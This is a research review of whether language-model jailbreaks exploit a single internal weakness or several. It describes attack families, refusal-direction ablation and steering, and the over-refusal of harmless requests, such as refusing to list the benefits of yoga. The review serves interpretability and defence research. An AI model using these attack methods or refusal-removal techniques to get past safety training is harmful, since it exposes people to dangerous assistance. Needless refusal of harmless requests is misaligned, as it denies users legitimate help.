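# Do jailbreaks of language models exploit one internal weakness or many?

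## Refusal, jailbreaks and the activations inside a model

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model comply with a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists more than thirty published methods. Some wrap the request in a story, some translate it into a language that safety training barely covers, and some append a string of characters that looks meaningless to people. Researchers usually sort jailbreaks by these visible differences, but they can also sort them by their effect on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. Sorting them this way has not yet settled whether they exploit one weakness, a few, or nearly as many as there are methods.

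### How a model learns to refuse

A language model begins as a text predictor. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to guess the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the product of this stage, the base model, has no trained habit of refusing. Refusal comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers turn the predictor into an assistant. In the simplest version they collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model's weights until the refusals become likely. They mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model that saw only refusals would tend to refuse everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as

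$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request and $y_r$ is its refusal, while $x_b$ is a harmless request and $y_a$ is its helpful answer. The penalty $\ell$ grows as the model gives the desired answer a lower probability. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two halves.

That formula contains no measure of harm, so training strengthens whatever internal signal separates the two sets of requests. That signal could be harmfulness, but it could also be wording, grammar or tone, which harmful training requests have in common too.

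Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, showed that the wording of refusals in training data can change which prompts a model refuses. They trained several base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, keeping the harmful requests the same and changing only the form of the refusals. In one version, each refusal opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason. In the other, it gave only the reason. They then tested the models on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of these questions after training with the apologies and 71% after training without them. Its compliance with plainly harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

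### The main families of attack

In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, an attacker takes a harmful request that the model would refuse, transforms it, and submits the result. A judge then compares the model's response with the original request rather than the transformed one, and the attack succeeds if the response fulfils it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. The judge may be a list of stock refusal phrases or a second language model, and the choice affects the rate. For example, a phrase list counts a useless reply as a success if it omits the apology, although any sensible reader would call it a failure.

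An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that share a surface technique. Persona attacks assign the model a character who is not bound by the usual rules. Fictional and hypothetical framing places the request inside a story or thought experiment. Persuasion attacks supply a reason to comply, such as an appeal to authority or a worthy purpose. Obfuscation attacks disguise the request with ciphers, altered spelling, ASCII art or program code, but leave its meaning recoverable. Low-resource-language attacks translate the request into a language scarce in the training data. Optimised suffixes are strings added to the end of the request by a search program, which keeps whichever tokens make a compliant answer more probable. Distraction attacks bury the request among harmless ones, and multi-turn attacks approach it gradually over a conversation. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening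 words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Xu and colleagues leave prefilling out of their threat model because it manipulates the model from outside the prompt, but it has become a useful test case for researchers who study how refusal works inside the model.

### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for each token, several thousand of them in a mid-sized model, and this list is the token's activation. The activation works as a running total. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the activation $x_i^{(l)}$ of token $i$ at layer $l$ changes in two steps:

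$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention step brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it, and the second step (the MLP, a small network) transforms each token's activation separately. Both steps add their results to the token's existing activation. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they usually study it because every layer reads from it and writes to it.

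An activation with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some concept gets stronger or weaker. The standard recipe for finding one is the difference of means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and average the activations at a chosen layer and token; do the same for harmless prompts; subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

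In a toy model whose activations have only two entries, suppose two harmful prompts give (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2), and two harmless prompts give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The direction is the difference between the means, (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1). An activation's score along it is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. The harmful mean scores 3×5 + 1×2 = 17, the harmless mean scores 7, and the midpoint is 12. A new prompt at (4, 2) scores 14, above the midpoint, so it falls on the harmful side.

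The token at which activations are read matters as much as the layer. A chat model receives the user's request between fixed markers, so a few tokens separate the end of the request from the start of the answer. The harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests at the request's last token, while the refusal direction separates refused from accepted requests just before the answer begins. In ordinary use the two are correlated, since models mostly refuse harmful requests, and much of the dispute over jailbreaks is about whether an attack can change one without changing the other.

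### Four tools

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to give new ones a score, such as the chance that a prompt is harmful. The difference of means can serve as a crude probe, and the common alternative is logistic regression, which fits a boundary between the classes. A direction that detects a property well may not control behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on one model and found that logistic regression was better at detecting deception, while the difference of means was better at inducing it. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false beliefs.

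Probes can also respond to the wrong features of a prompt. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sources. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of these probes recognised only 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection it had not seen. The researchers then made harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A Llama probe misclassified about four in five of these rewrites as harmful. When they paraphrased the rewrites into different sentence patterns, accuracy returned to 96%. The probe had largely learned the phrasing of questions in harmful datasets.

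Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour by adding it, at a chosen strength, to the activations a prompt produces and checking whether the answer changes. In the toy model, adding (3, 1) to the harmless mean (2, 1) gives the harmful mean, (5, 2). Ablation instead removes whatever an activation has along the direction, which sends both means to the same point, (−0.1, 0.3). Arditi and colleagues used both methods on real models and could suppress or induce refusal with a single direction. The case for one shared weakness rests on this result. However, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) found in *PatchBench* that steering methods which blocked a jailbreak and its close variants could also make the model refuse harmless prompts with similar wording.

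Activation patching normally means copying an activation from one run of a model into the same place in another, to test whether that activation matters to the model's behaviour. Canesse and colleagues also use the name for steering. Almost any large replacement changes something, which can make the results misleading. Kwon (2026) ran into this problem in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, while studying the prefill attack on small open models. Copying in the average activation from harmful prompts at the start of the answer restored refusal every time, but so did copying in the average from harmless prompts. The patch had merely disrupted the forced opening. The first result alone would have suggested, wrongly, that the attack had removed a harm signal and the patch had put it back.

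A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into parts that people can try to name. An activation $h$ goes in; out come a much longer list $z$, almost all zeros, and a reconstruction $\hat h$ of the original:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ is the function that keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, which may respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of weapons. The features need not be the ones the model itself computes with, though *Position* (2026), a critique of causal claims in this research, notes that researchers usually assume they are without stating it. An attack may work by suppressing a safety feature, which a researcher who looks only at active features will miss. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026)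 addresses this by scoring features on how strongly they should have responded to a prompt and what suppressed them.

### Wrong-trigger vulnerabilities

Here, "wrong-trigger vulnerability" means a flaw in which an internal signal other than the harmfulness of the request causes refusal or compliance. The term is not established. The definition covers both over-refusal and jailbreaks. In over-refusal, a harmless request activates the signal and the model refuses. In a jailbreak, the model complies with a harmful request because the signal that normally produces refusal is missing or because another signal has caused compliance.

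Over-refusal is the easier one to study, and Xue and colleagues gave the clearest account of it in March 2026. They argue that much of a harmful training request is harmless. If someone asks for help making a video of actors posing as satisfied customers, only the deceit deserves a refusal, not the request for help or for a video. Training attaches the refusal to the whole request, including the harmless parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

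To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep everything else. They kept a result only if GPT-4o would answer it. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally to retrieve them. They also produced three rewordings of each trigger, each less like the original. Then they gave new safety training to a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had already been removed, and measured how often it refused.

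| Harmless test prompts | Before safety training | Refusals only (α = 1) | Mostly helpful answers (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal triggers | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Rewording, level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Rewording, level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Rewording, level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column is weak evidence, since a model trained only on refusals can meet its objective by refusing everything. The last column is stronger evidence because the training also included harmless requests with helpful answers. The model still refused most of the triggers, and it refused less often as the wording moved away from the training data. Xue and colleagues then looked inside a Llama 2 model after similar training. For each harmless query, they found the most similar triggers, measuring similarity by the angle between activations at the last token from layer 15 upwards.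 The queries that the model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered.

That comparison is a correlation, but their remedy comes closer to a causal test. They replaced the usual harmless training data, about 22,000 general instructions, with only 248 examples built from the triggers and paired with helpful answers. Llama 3 then refused 21% of ordinary user queries, down from 57% but still four times the rate before any safety training. Its refusals of harmless database questions fell from 99% to 5%. Attack success on the harmful benchmarks rose from 0–1.4% to 2–8%. Changing what the model learned to associate with the triggers therefore changed its refusals, but also made it somewhat less safe.

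Some of the results fit the trigger account badly. When the harmless data were general instructions, the same model refused 96% of a set of school arithmetic problems. Those problems seem unlikely to contain phrases from harmful requests, so the model had probably learned something cruder than a list of triggers. The measurements are also coarse, because Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keywords and relied on GPT-4o to decide what counted as harmless residue.

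If surface cues alone drove refusal, rewording a harmful request in bland vocabulary would be enough to jailbreak a model. Kwon tested this on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B with four groups of 120 prompts. The model refused 100% of harmful prompts, whether or not they contained alarming words. It also refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous and 8% of ordinary harmless ones. The harmless groups came from different datasets, so the gap between 59% and 8% overstates the effect of the words alone. The harmful groups came from the same dataset, so that comparison is cleaner, but refusal was already at its maximum, which could hide an effect. On SmolLM2, a model with weaker refusal, dropping the alarming words lowered refusal of harmful prompts only from 66% to 59%.

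Alarming words can make models refuse harmless requests, but models still refuse most harmful requests that don't contain them. If jailbreaks exploit a wrong trigger for refusal, it is subtler than vocabulary, and finding it requires looking at the activations.

### Three things "architectural" can mean

Writers often call jailbreaks an architectural problem, and the word has three uses that lead to different remedies.

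A weakness can lie in the transformer design: the layers, the attention step, and the single stream of tokens that carries both instructions and material to process. Engineers choose these before training starts. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, locate the weakness there when they trace prompt injection to the fact that any text in a model's context can influence its next action. (Prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user, whereas a jailbreak targets the model's own safety training; the two overlap.) A weakness of this kind should appear in every transformer and might be absent from other designs. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreak prompts and harmless ones separate in the internal activations of both transformers and Mamba, a design without attention, so at least that trace does not depend on the transformer.

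It can also refer to the organisation a model acquires in training: which directions and features it forms, and which of them lead to refusal. This can differ between two models with identical designs. In a small demonstration by Kim and Kim, the same base model ended up with a different boundary depending on which of two kinds of refusal text it was trained on. A developer can in principle repair a weakness of this kind by training the model differently.

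Finally, it can refer to the system around a deployed model, including filters that screen the user's input and the model's output. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 such filters from 17 developers. When harmless requests were put into jailbreak formats, the typical specialised detector raised a false alarm 50% of the time, against 14% for general-purpose language models used as filters. The specialised detectors reacted to the form of the prompt, so a filter can have a wrong trigger that is separate from any in the model behind it. If an attack on a commercial product fails, the filter may have stopped it, so the failure doesn't show whether the model itself is vulnerable.

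### Sorting by appearance and sorting by activation

Waibl and colleagues also offer a good current example of a surface taxonomy, which divides 13 techniques into three groups by how the attacker produces the prompt. Language and symbol obfuscation covers encodings, low-resource languages, structural obfuscation, ASCII art, small alterations to harmful words, and adversarial suffixes. Cognitive and psychological hacking covers personas, appeals to authority, hypothetical framing, nested fictions, and attacks on weaknesses the model shares with people. Semantic and structural manipulation covers placing the request at the end of a series of harmless questions and answers, and hiding it in the middle of one.

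This works well for testing filters, because a filter sees only text. For instance, it showed that the median detection rate across all the filters tested was under 12% for requests drawn as character pictures. But there is no particular reason to treat it as a guide to the model's internals, and careful authors do not. Damianakis and Psounis, who sort prompt injections by which part of the text the attacker alters, state that they do not claim their map matches the target model's internal space.

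To sort jailbreaks by activation, a researcher picks a harmful request that the model refuses and compares its activations with and without each jailbreak. In the toy model, the harmful mean (5, 2) scores 17 and the midpoint is 12. Suppose a persona prompt moves the activation to (3, 1), which scores 10, on the harmless side. If a cipher also moves it to (3, 1), the two attacks belong in the same group, however different they look. If a second persona prompt moves it to (4, 5), the score is still 17, so this attack must have made the model comply in some other way. A surface taxonomy would group the two persona prompts together, while sorting by activation groups the first one with the cipher. Xu and colleagues point out that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different vulnerabilities and call for different defences.

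There are three views of what such a sorting would show. On the one-mechanism view, every successful jailbreak, whatever its form, weakens a single internal signal that produces refusal. On the few-stages view, a model detects that a request is harmful before it triggers refusal, with a separate direction in its activations for each stage, and every jailbreak disrupts one of a small number of such stages. On the many-mechanisms view, each kind of attack exploits a different weakness, and repairing one leaves the others open.

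## The case that all jailbreaks exploit one weakness

Safety training teaches a model to respond to thousands of different harmful requests in the same way, by refusing. If the model produces these refusals through a single internal signal, any successful jailbreak must keep that signal low, because otherwise the model would refuse. Jailbreaks as different as a persona and a string of nonsense characters could then have the same effect inside the model. The case for a single weakness therefore holds only if refusal depends on one signal and the jailbreaks people use work by weakening it.

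### A single direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues supplied the first half of this case in 2024. In each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), they found a direction that governs refusal. Removing it stops the model from refusing. When the researchers added it to Gemma 7B, for instance, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. They described their finding as an existence proof and left open what the direction represents, since it could be harm or danger as easily as refusal.

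Editing activations differs from writing a prompt, so the claim that jailbreak prompts suppress the refusal direction needed its own test. Arditi and colleagues tested one optimised suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful requests in three versions: alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the activations lay strongly along the refusal direction for the plain requests and those with the random string, but with the suffix they resembled the activations of harmless requests. The drop along the refusal direction came largely from the eight attention heads (units that work in parallel within the attention step) that add most to it. These heads normally draw on the tokens of the harmful request, but with the suffix present they drew on its tokens instead. This is a plausible account of how an attack lowers the refusal signal,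 but the evidence comes from one suffix and one model.

Later work has complicated the first half. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals on safety grounds, such as hate speech and help with crime, and refusals of incomplete questions or requests that assume the model has a body. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical similarity between two refusal directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet steering along any of the 11 had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together.

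Removing the safety direction had a narrower effect. Safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. This weakens the one-mechanism view only slightly, because jailbreaks target safety refusals, and the safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled the other refusal directions.

### Whether one attack's vector reverses the others

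In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested the second half on many attacks at once. They ran 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on seven open chat models. Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B were easy to jailbreak, while three Llama models resisted most of the attacks.

For each type of jailbreak, the researchers built a jailbreak vector, which records how that attack moves the model's activations. They ran a harmful request with and without the jailbreak, read the activation at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer, and subtracted the plain version from the jailbroken one. Then they averaged the differences over 282 requests:

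$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\left(a_i^{\text{jailbreak } j} - a_i^{\text{plain}}\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation for request $i$, and $D$ is the set of requests. In the toy model from the previous section, plain harmful requests are at (5, 2). If a persona prompt moves them to (3, 1), its vector is (−2, −1). If a second attack moves them to (2, 3), its vector is (−3, 1). The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 5/√50, or about 0.71, so the attacks move the requests in similar but not identical directions.

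In the four susceptible models, every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive similarity, and the average for each model fell between 0.49 and 0.66. Vectors in these models might all resemble one another for reasons unrelated to jailbreaking, so Ball and colleagues used two other vectors as controls, one for translating a request into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and one for happiness. Both were markedly less similar to the jailbreak vectors, although the gap was smaller in MPT.

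Ball and colleagues treated similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 as evidence that attacks share something, while Joad and colleagues treated similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between refusal directions as evidence that the directions differ. Both readings are fair. Two random vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions have a similarity near 0, so these values are far above chance. But a similarity of 0.6 means that one vector accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the other. These similarities don't show whether the shared part or the remainder makes the jailbreak work.

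Steering can test whether a vector learned from one type of jailbreak stops another. The researchers collected 20 successful jailbreaks of each effective type, subtracted one type's vector at every token while the model ran, and counted how many of the jailbreaks still succeeded. They scaled all vectors to the same length and used a random vector of that length as a control. In the toy model, the second attack leaves the activation at (2, 3), which scores 9 on the harmfulness direction, below the midpoint of 12. Subtracting the persona vector moves the activation to (4, 4), which scores 16, so the vector learned from one attack undoes the other.

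The same thing happened in the real models. In the four susceptible ones, subtracting a random vector left 57 to 71% of the jailbreaks working. Subtracting the least effective jailbreak vector left 14% working, averaged across attacks, and most jailbreak vectors left under 5%. In Qwen, no vector left more than 1%. One vector was built from optimised suffixes, which to a reader have nothing in common with a persona or a writing task. Subtracting it stopped every jailbreak of every type in the three models where the researchers could build it.

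The experiment also worked in reverse. Adding a jailbreak vector to plain harmful requests made Vicuna 13B comply in 34 to 83% of cases, depending on the vector, compared with 3% for a random vector. In Qwen the range was 27 to 93%, compared with zero. The vectors can therefore both stop jailbreaks and produce them, which is about the strongest evidence steering can give that they capture something that affects whether a model complies.

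The transfer was uneven, however. On Vicuna 13B, the vector from an attack that asks for an encyclopedia article left 35% of the jailbreaks using one kind of persona working, while that persona's vector stopped all the encyclopedia jailbreaks. A single mechanism could still explain this if all the vectors have the same length and each mixes a shared component with features particular to its attack. Vectors with more attack-specific content would then carry less of the shared component and transfer less well.

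### How much of the shared part is harmfulness

The obvious candidate for the shared component is the model's representation of harm. Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them, and in three of the four susceptible models the jailbreak vectors pointed substantially against it. To see how much of the transfer this explained, they removed the harmfulness direction $h$ from each jailbreak vector and repeated the steering with what remained:

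$$r_j = v_j - \frac{v_j \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\, h$$

In the toy model, $h$ is (3, 1). Removing the component along $h$ turns the persona vector (−2, −1) into (0.1, −0.3) and the second vector (−3, 1) into (−0.6, 1.8). The resulting vectors point in opposite directions, so harmfulness accounted for all of the similarity between the two attacks. In the real models, similarities fell only slightly after the removal. The effect on behaviour was much larger, as the table shows.

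| Model | Attack types steered | Still succeeding: full vector | Still succeeding: harmfulness removed | Still succeeding: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13 | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13 | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 12 | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 14 | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 2.5% | 18.8% | 85.3% |
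| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

(For Llama 3 8B, the paper's summary gives 35.4% in the fourth column, which duplicates the figure for Llama 3.2. The detailed results average 18.8%.)

In most models, then, the vectors work largely by lowering the harm signal. When the harm component is removed from them, they lose a large part of their effect but still beat the random control. In MPT, the removal changed almost nothing. Either MPT's jailbreaks share a component that has little to do with harm, or the measured direction missed part of how MPT represents harm. Ball and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, since they used only one method to extract the harmfulness direction.

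Results also vary widely around these averages. With harmfulness removed, the vector from one attack that restricts writing style still cut success on Vicuna 13B to 10%. The vector from an attack that disguises the request as a data-formatting task left success at 71%, slightly higher than the random vector did. The harm signal seems to be all that transfers for some attacks, while others also have a second component that transfers. That second component is a problem for a strict one-mechanism view, but it is compatible with a looser view in which harm is the main shared target.

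The size of the drop in the harm signal also did not predict success. In most models, successful jailbreaks lowered the signal at the end of the instruction. The largest drops came from attacks that bury the request among unrelated tasks, but these were not the most successful. One persona attack barely lowered the signal in Qwen, yet it succeeded about 96% of the time. If jailbreaks worked only by suppressing the harm signal, bigger drops should generally mean more successes, although this relation could be weaker if any drop past a certain point is enough.

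### What the steering tests leave out

Ball and colleagues studied seven models and 26 attacks, but their transfer tests covered only some of those attacks in each model because they could build meaningful vectors only for attacks that worked. That left 12 to 14 types in each susceptible model and two or three in each Llama model. The Llama results rest on 37 to 50 jailbreaks per model.

The sample of attacks is also skewed. Ball and colleagues excluded requests in standard text encodings, attacks that need control of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and multi-turn attacks. Several simpler disguises, such as altered spelling, succeeded too rarely to yield a vector. The sample therefore contains few obfuscation attacks, which are the most likely to work differently because a model that doesn't decode a request at first has no harm signal to suppress. Ball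 and colleagues also say that attacks that build up over many examples may work through distinct processes.

Subtracting a vector also has side effects. The random vector stopped 29 to 43% of the jailbreaks in the susceptible models, sometimes by ruining the answer. In one case, success fell to zero because Vicuna 13B produced only a blank line. The jailbreak vectors usually produced proper refusals, so the comparison still favours them. But they lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models and 16 in Qwen. Transfer looked perfect in Qwen, perhaps partly because the intervention was strong enough to disturb the model generally. A weaker intervention might show differences between attacks.

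### A boundary instead of a direction

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, also argue for a common mechanism, but of a different kind. They objected that earlier studies, which typically used about 100 prompts, contradicted one another. With 100 prompts of each type, a straight line separated harmful from harmless activations, and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. When they raised the harmful and harmless samples to 5,000 each, about half the jailbreaks grouped with the harmful prompts and the clear linear boundary disappeared.

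The study's full collection of 32,507 samples consists of 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 harmful ones and 3,951 jailbreaks from seven attack methods. One method supplied nearly half of the jailbreaks, and another supplied only 110. Every activation came from one model, Vicuna 7B.

Gao and colleagues projected these activations into two dimensions and found that harmful prompts formed a cluster, while jailbreaks of all seven kinds fell mostly outside it, starting in the early layers. They call the edge of the cluster the safety boundary. On this account, a jailbreak works by moving the activations out of the region where the model detects harm, and different jailbreaks can move them in different directions. All jailbreaks would then exploit the same weakness, the region's limited size. This is a looser claim than the one Ball and colleagues tested, and it doesn't imply that one attack's vector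 would reverse another's.

To find the boundary, the researchers pushed the activations of harmful prompts a set distance in a random direction. Refusals fell most sharply at distances between 10 and 20 in the first layer, and at larger distances in deeper layers. However, the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an off-topic or incoherent answer also counted as a jailbreak. One of their strongest pushes made the model start a slide presentation. Ball and colleagues, who judged the content of answers, found that adding a random vector produced jailbreaks in at most 19% of cases. Refusals may therefore have fallen as much because the model stopped working properly as because it stopped detecting harm.

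Gao and colleagues turned the idea into a defence that squeezes unusual activation values back towards the average:

$$x' = \alpha \tanh\big(\beta (x - \mu)\big) + \mu$$

Here $x$ is one entry of an activation and $\mu$ is the average entry at that layer. The function $\tanh$ flattens out for large inputs, which keeps every entry within $\alpha$ of $\mu$, and $\beta$ controls how soon the flattening starts. An automatic search chose the layers and settings using only one attack, a universal suffix, so the defence's performance on other attacks is a useful test of transfer.

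The abstract reports that the defence blocked over 98% of jailbreaks on average. That matches the results for Llama 2 7B, where it blocked an average of 98% across four attacks, but this model already blocked 74% without any defence. On Vicuna 7B, the average rose from 13% to 70%. The defence blocked every optimised suffix, but only 76% of prompts rewritten by an attacking model, 58% of nested fictions and 44% of prompts evolved by a search for readable wording. In a larger test with six attacks, it blocked an average of 84%. It blocked at least 92% of prompts from each of five attacks, but only 21% of the evolved prompts, up from 3% with no defence. A defence tuned on suffixes therefore worked against several unfamiliar attacks but mostly failed against one, which is more transfer than we would expect if each attack exploited a separate weakness, but less than if they all exploited the same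 one.

### Components that promote refusal and compliance

If attacks share a mechanism, the same parts of the network should behave the same way under each of them. In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026), He, Wang and colleagues looked for such parts in five models under seven attack strategies. They report that, in general, jailbreaks strengthen components that promote compliance and weaken components that promote refusal. The five models are closely related, since three are Llama models and the other two are versions of Vicuna, which was made by further training Llama models.

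The researchers first trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests. In the early layers, the probes classified most jailbreak prompts as safe. In the later layers, the classifications differed by attack. On Llama 2 7B, the probes classified nested fictions and code obfuscation as safe through the last layer. They shifted back to classifying evolved prompts and prompts rewritten by an attacking model as harmful, even though those attacks had also succeeded.

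Next the researchers measured how strongly each attention head pushes the model towards a word of refusal, such as "Sorry", over a word of compliance, such as "Sure". For a component $c$ with output $F_c(x)$ on prompt $x$, the refusal score is

$$rs_c = F_c(x)\,W_{\text{refuse}} - F_c(x)\,W_{\text{comply}}$$

where each $W$ is the vector the model uses to turn an activation into a score for that word. In Llama 2 7B, one head stood out for refusal and another for compliance. The table gives their activation under each attack, scaled so that 1.00 is the refusal head's average on plain harmful requests and the compliance head's average on harmless ones.

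| Prompt (Llama 2 7B) | Compliance head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting by an attacking model | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Evolved persona prompt | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Mutated prompt templates | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Nested fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Code obfuscation | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Request rewritten as a formatting task | 1.00 | 0.38 |

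(The paper's text gives the refusal head 0.9997 under nested fiction. Its table has 0.0997, and only the lower figure fits the argument.)

In these results, only the last three attacks both weakened the refusal head and activated the compliance head. Suffixes and attacker-model rewriting activated the compliance head but left the refusal head at full strength, while evolved and mutated prompts weakened the refusal head and barely affected the compliance head. In Vicuna 7B, two attacks left the refusal head at or marginally above its normal level for harmful requests.

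A defender of the one-mechanism view can reply that the balance between the heads is what matters. This balance is the compliance head's activation minus the refusal head's. In Llama 2 7B, it is −1.02 for a plain harmful request and ranges from −0.74 to 0.90 under the seven attacks, so every attack moved it towards compliance. All seven attacks did the same in the other four models. He and colleagues found that the balance correlated with how safe the probe rated a jailbreak prompt, with coefficients from 0.64 in Vicuna 7B to 0.79 in Llama 2 7B.

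This reply nearly amounts to restating that the jailbreaks worked. A model that answers has to favour words of compliance over words of refusal, and the researchers picked these heads because they influence those words. The two correlated measures aren't independent, because the researchers chose the words by translating the probe's direction into vocabulary. He and colleagues also only observed the heads during jailbreaks and did not switch them on or off to see whether the jailbreaks failed. Their results show that the attacks converge near the output, but not whether they converge earlier.

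A single mechanism acting on the prompt would have to stop the model from refusing at the outset, but the evolved prompts suggest that some jailbreaks don't do this. He and colleagues tracked activations token by token and found that in some successful jailbreaks the model starts to refuse, with the refusal head strongly active, and then answers. With one evolved prompt, the refusal signal rose normally and faded only after the first few words.

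### What the view predicts

If all jailbreaks exploit one weakness, a fix learned from one family of attacks should work on all the others, including attacks not yet invented. Developers would then not need a separate fix for each new method. To support this prediction, a fix must beat a random intervention of the same size, work about as well on other families as on the one it was learned from, and leave the model able to answer ordinary questions.

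Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) put the view most boldly in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They wrote that attacks share a "universal mechanism", which is to remove the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found. They then simulated attacks by removing this direction during training, instead of searching for attack prompts, so that the models learned to refuse without relying on it. This made three models significantly more robust against a wide range of attacks, with much less computation than earlier methods. If attacks exploited unrelated weaknesses, we would have little reason to expect one simulated attack to help against many.

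Evidence from newer models also supports the idea that jailbreaks exploit one weakness. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* follows a harmful input as it changes step by step into a jailbreak.

A 2026 paper tested five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families and found that successful jailbreaks, whatever the attack method, exploit directions of escape from refusal that are already present at the plain harmful request. Some models were easier to jailbreak than others, and in the two Qwen3 models many jailbreaks succeeded within the first 5% of the change. The finding supports a common kind of weakness, but there is more than one escape direction, and different attacks could use different ones.

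Models that accept images show a more limited kind of transfer. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) tested a defence that removes a jailbreak direction from the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Replacing the original direction, estimated from the HADES dataset, with directions estimated from two other datasets changed attack success rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. Directions estimated from one category of harm, such as financial harm, also worked on the other four. This shows that the direction doesn't depend on the topic of the request, but it is weaker evidence about attack families, since the tests varied the harmful content more than the technique.

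The prediction has therefore held best for steering in the middle layers of older, easily jailbroken models, and only in part for the boundary defence, which missed most of the evolved prompts. Some tools built on a shared signal have failed outright, such as probes that were trained on certain attacks and missed others. Even if the prediction had always held, it would not prove that all jailbreaks exploit one weakness, because one fix can block several attacks that have different causes.

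## The case that different jailbreaks exploit different weaknesses

Defenders of the many-mechanisms view can argue that steering may counter different jailbreaks without repairing the weaknesses they exploit. Similarly, a warden with a whistle can warn people of a fire whether someone has covered the smoke detector or cut the wire to the siren, but the whistle repairs neither fault. Defenders can accept that one direction controls refusal and that every successful jailbreak ends with the model favouring compliant words. Both facts concern the end of a long computation, and jailbreaks could still exploit different weaknesses earlier in it.

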